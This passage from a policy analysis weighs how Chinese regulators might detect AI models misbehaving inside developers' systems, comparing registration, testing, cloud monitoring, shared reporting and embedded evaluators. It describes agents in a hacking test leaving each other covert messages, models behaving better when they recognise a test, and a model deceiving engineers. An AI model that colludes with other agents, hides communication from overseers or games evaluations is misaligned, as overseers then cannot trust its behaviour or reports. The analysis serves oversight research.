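Coordinated reporting and verification are two of the study's five areas for cooperation. Verification would let outsiders check whether companies have kept their safety promises and compare them over time. The study also calls for model evaluations that produce comparable evidence. China's May 2026 opinions on agents include a narrower version of the reporting idea. According to Xinhua, they propose exploring information sharing and early warning for the agent supply chain.

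For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the study also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and giving people ways to take over a system, reduce its functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down. These recommendations cover most of what Zhang and colleagues propose, and they come from an organisation close to the CAC. They do not commit the CAC to anything, since the researchers state that their conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country.

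Shared reporting only helps after someone has noticed a problem. If a developer never reads its agents' logs, it has nothing to share.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has argued for putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. This was the first of three steps that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Anthropic committed to the step unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

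METR did a short version of this when it spent six days at OpenAI after the damage. A permanent evaluator with access to the same records could have been there on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the hacking test and decided that the run could continue. She might have asked why supposedly isolated agents were leaving each other messages and insisted on an answer. She might also have agreed with the staff, who were experts too. With tens of thousands of agents running, she would have depended on the company's alerts to know where to look.

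An embedded evaluator's usefulness would depend on whether she could report directly to a regulator. If she could do so when she saw a model evading its controls, officials would no longer depend entirely on the company to tell them. If she could report only to the company's managers, she would be in much the same position as its other staff.

China has not proposed embedded evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA in September 2026. Its approach relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Embedding evaluators would also be politically awkward. China Daily described the American executives' calls to moderate AI development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook". Officials could adopt the measure without mentioning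 where it came from, as the Shanghai framework did to some extent with capability thresholds. They would probably choose evaluators from CAICT or a state-backed laboratory. Regulators might trust these evaluators more than an independent group, but the companies might trust them less.

### The proposals compared

The entries below are judgments about what each proposal would do for a model that misbehaves inside its developer's systems.

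| Proposal | Would anyone notice? | Could officials judge its seriousness before harm? | Would officials hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy as a condition of registration | Sometimes, through tests; probably not in training | Yes, for abilities with a threshold | At registration; earlier if the rules require notices |
| Voluntary yellow and red lines | Sometimes, through tests | Yes, for the same abilities | Only if the developer chooses |
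| Tests by CNCERT or CAICT | Only in the models they receive | Possibly, with an agreed scale | Yes, from the testers |
| Monitoring by cloud providers | Only on rented machines | No | If providers have a duty to report |
| Coordinated reporting | Only if the developer already knows | With common criteria | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Often | Yes, with agreed criteria | If evaluators may contact officials |

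Registration and embedded evaluators would work best together. The safety policy would define what counts as serious, and the evaluator would see events in training that the company's tests had missed. Neither would require CNCERT to detect events inside a company through network monitoring. CNCERT could turn confidential findings into practical advice for everyone else, which it already does well.

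### How much Chinese developers already test and publish

Chinese developers have made several promises about safety, but most have published little about how they keep them. In May 2024, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai joined seventeen foreign companies in signing commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not develop or release a model. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. Many of the foreign signatories had not either, so the problem is not unique to Chinese companies.

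In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks. In July 2025 five more companies signed an updated version that added a promise to assess the risk of misuse in frontier fields.

The eighteen companies that disclosed their work that month listed 43 practices across six areas, according to CAICT. That is an average of 2.4 each, so the typical company described its work in fewer than half of the areas. The practices included team structures, testing methods and emergency response arrangements. This information is useful, but a description of a company's testing method can't replace its test results, which only three of the thirteen developers in Concordia AI's survey had published.

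A company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, as DeepSeek has reportedly done. But a systematic 2025 comparison of American and Chinese policy documents, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, and their developers may now have more reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

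Private tests would be enough for an emergency system if the results reached someone who could act on them. The CAC could ask for the results confidentially at registration, and the public would not need to see details of how a model might help someone poison people.

### Cost, self-reporting and weak tests

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, especially uplift studies, which need volunteers, supervisors and a safe substitute for the dangerous task. A thirty-person company that has adapted Qwen to answer questions about tax law should not have to run such tests. Regulators could require them only for the most capable models, perhaps using the computing threshold that TC260 proposed in 2024. A state-backed laboratory could also run the tests for all developers, which would spread the cost and make the results comparable.

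Delay costs large companies more than testing does. Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, argues that the high cost of pausing development gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A company that writes its own thresholds can set them just above what its next model can do. It can also change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying in effect that it could not solve the problem alone while competitors continued. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises too gradually for any single step to look alarming.

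These are good reasons to make safety policies compulsory, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. A rule that bound every Chinese developer would at least remove their fear of losing to a domestic rival, though they would still fear losing to American companies, as officials do.

Weak tests are harder to fix by regulation. CAICT says the industry has not agreed on testing methods, data sets or measures, so different institutions' results are hard to compare. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. CAICT lists remedies that researchers are trying, such as misleading a model about whether it is in training or in use, disguising a test as an ordinary task, and reading the model's reasoning as well as its answers. All of them become less reliable as models get better at telling tests from real use.

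Registration makes this problem worse in one respect, because once a model has passed an official test, the company can point to the certificate when anyone raises a concern, and the official who approved the model has some reason to trust the certificate. Companies should still have to report what they find after a model passes.

### Open-weight models and the last chance to test

If a test turns out to be wrong, developers can withdraw or repair a model that runs on their own servers. They cannot do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the last useful test takes place before release. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and others will fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Testers should therefore also test a version with the safeguards removed in this way and measure which dangerous capabilities remain.

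A rule tied to registration could also miss some of these models. Chinese rules focus on companies that provide AI services, so a developer that only published its model's weights might never have to register. Companies that built services on the model would register instead, but according to CAICT, they often know little about its data or parameters and can only add protection from outside. They could test the model for dangerous abilities, but by then the weights would be public. Regulators would need to apply the duty to any developer that publishes a frontier model, whether or not it offers a service.

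Even that would cover only Chinese developers. If another country's developer released a dangerous model, CNCERT would have to rely on warning people and repairing the flaws the model exploited.

### Why companies would rather not hand over records

Agent logs and training records contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, including how it trains its models. They also contain what users wrote, and an American or European customer of a Chinese model might leave if it thought Chinese officials could read its requests.

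Chinese officials' interests make this worry reasonable. In the article in which he warned about American models, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first was to political security, through cheap AI-generated rumours and propaganda. He called for an AI safety supervision platform, stronger monitoring and early warning, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. HK01 does not report what the platform would collect. If it collected developers' logs, including users' questions on banned subjects, companies would have a reason to keep fewer records, leaving less evidence after an accident.

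Officials could reduce the problem by asking for less information. An evaluator could read the logs inside the company and send out only a description of what the model did. Companies can automate some of this work. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, monitors how people use its models while protecting their privacy. Zhang and colleagues also recommend blameless investigations, in which staff explain what went wrong without fear of punishment. Engineers might speak freely if they trusted this rule, which would depend on how officials treated the first company to report something embarrassing.

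### Whether China could simply require access

The reply to many of these objections is that Chinese regulators have more power over developers than regulators elsewhere do. In the United States, embedded evaluators depend on promises by the companies that invite them. Chinese regulators could add a frontier safety policy to the documents that companies must already submit at registration, which would be a modest change and would not have to wait for an AI law.

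Developers have accepted delays before. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to the same report on CNA. In March 2026 regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them and buys from them, as a legal scholar whom Zhang and colleagues cite points out. A developer with these ties to the state would find it difficult to refuse an evaluator.

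The state's many roles could also make it a less demanding regulator. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed to put AI into every industry, and officials whose careers depend on that campaign may not want to hear that a leading model deceives its engineers. The registration procedure also gives officials most of their leverage just before a launch, but the most worrying events may happen months earlier or in a model that the company uses only internally.

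Even with full access to developers' records, officials would need people who could interpret them. METR's researchers needed AI tools to get through about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident. CNCERT's analysts can analyze malware, but reading an agent's reasoning and judging whether it is lying requires different skills. The people in China best qualified to do this mostly work for the developers or for a few laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab. The CAC could quickly order a company to open its logs, but training people to read them would take longer.
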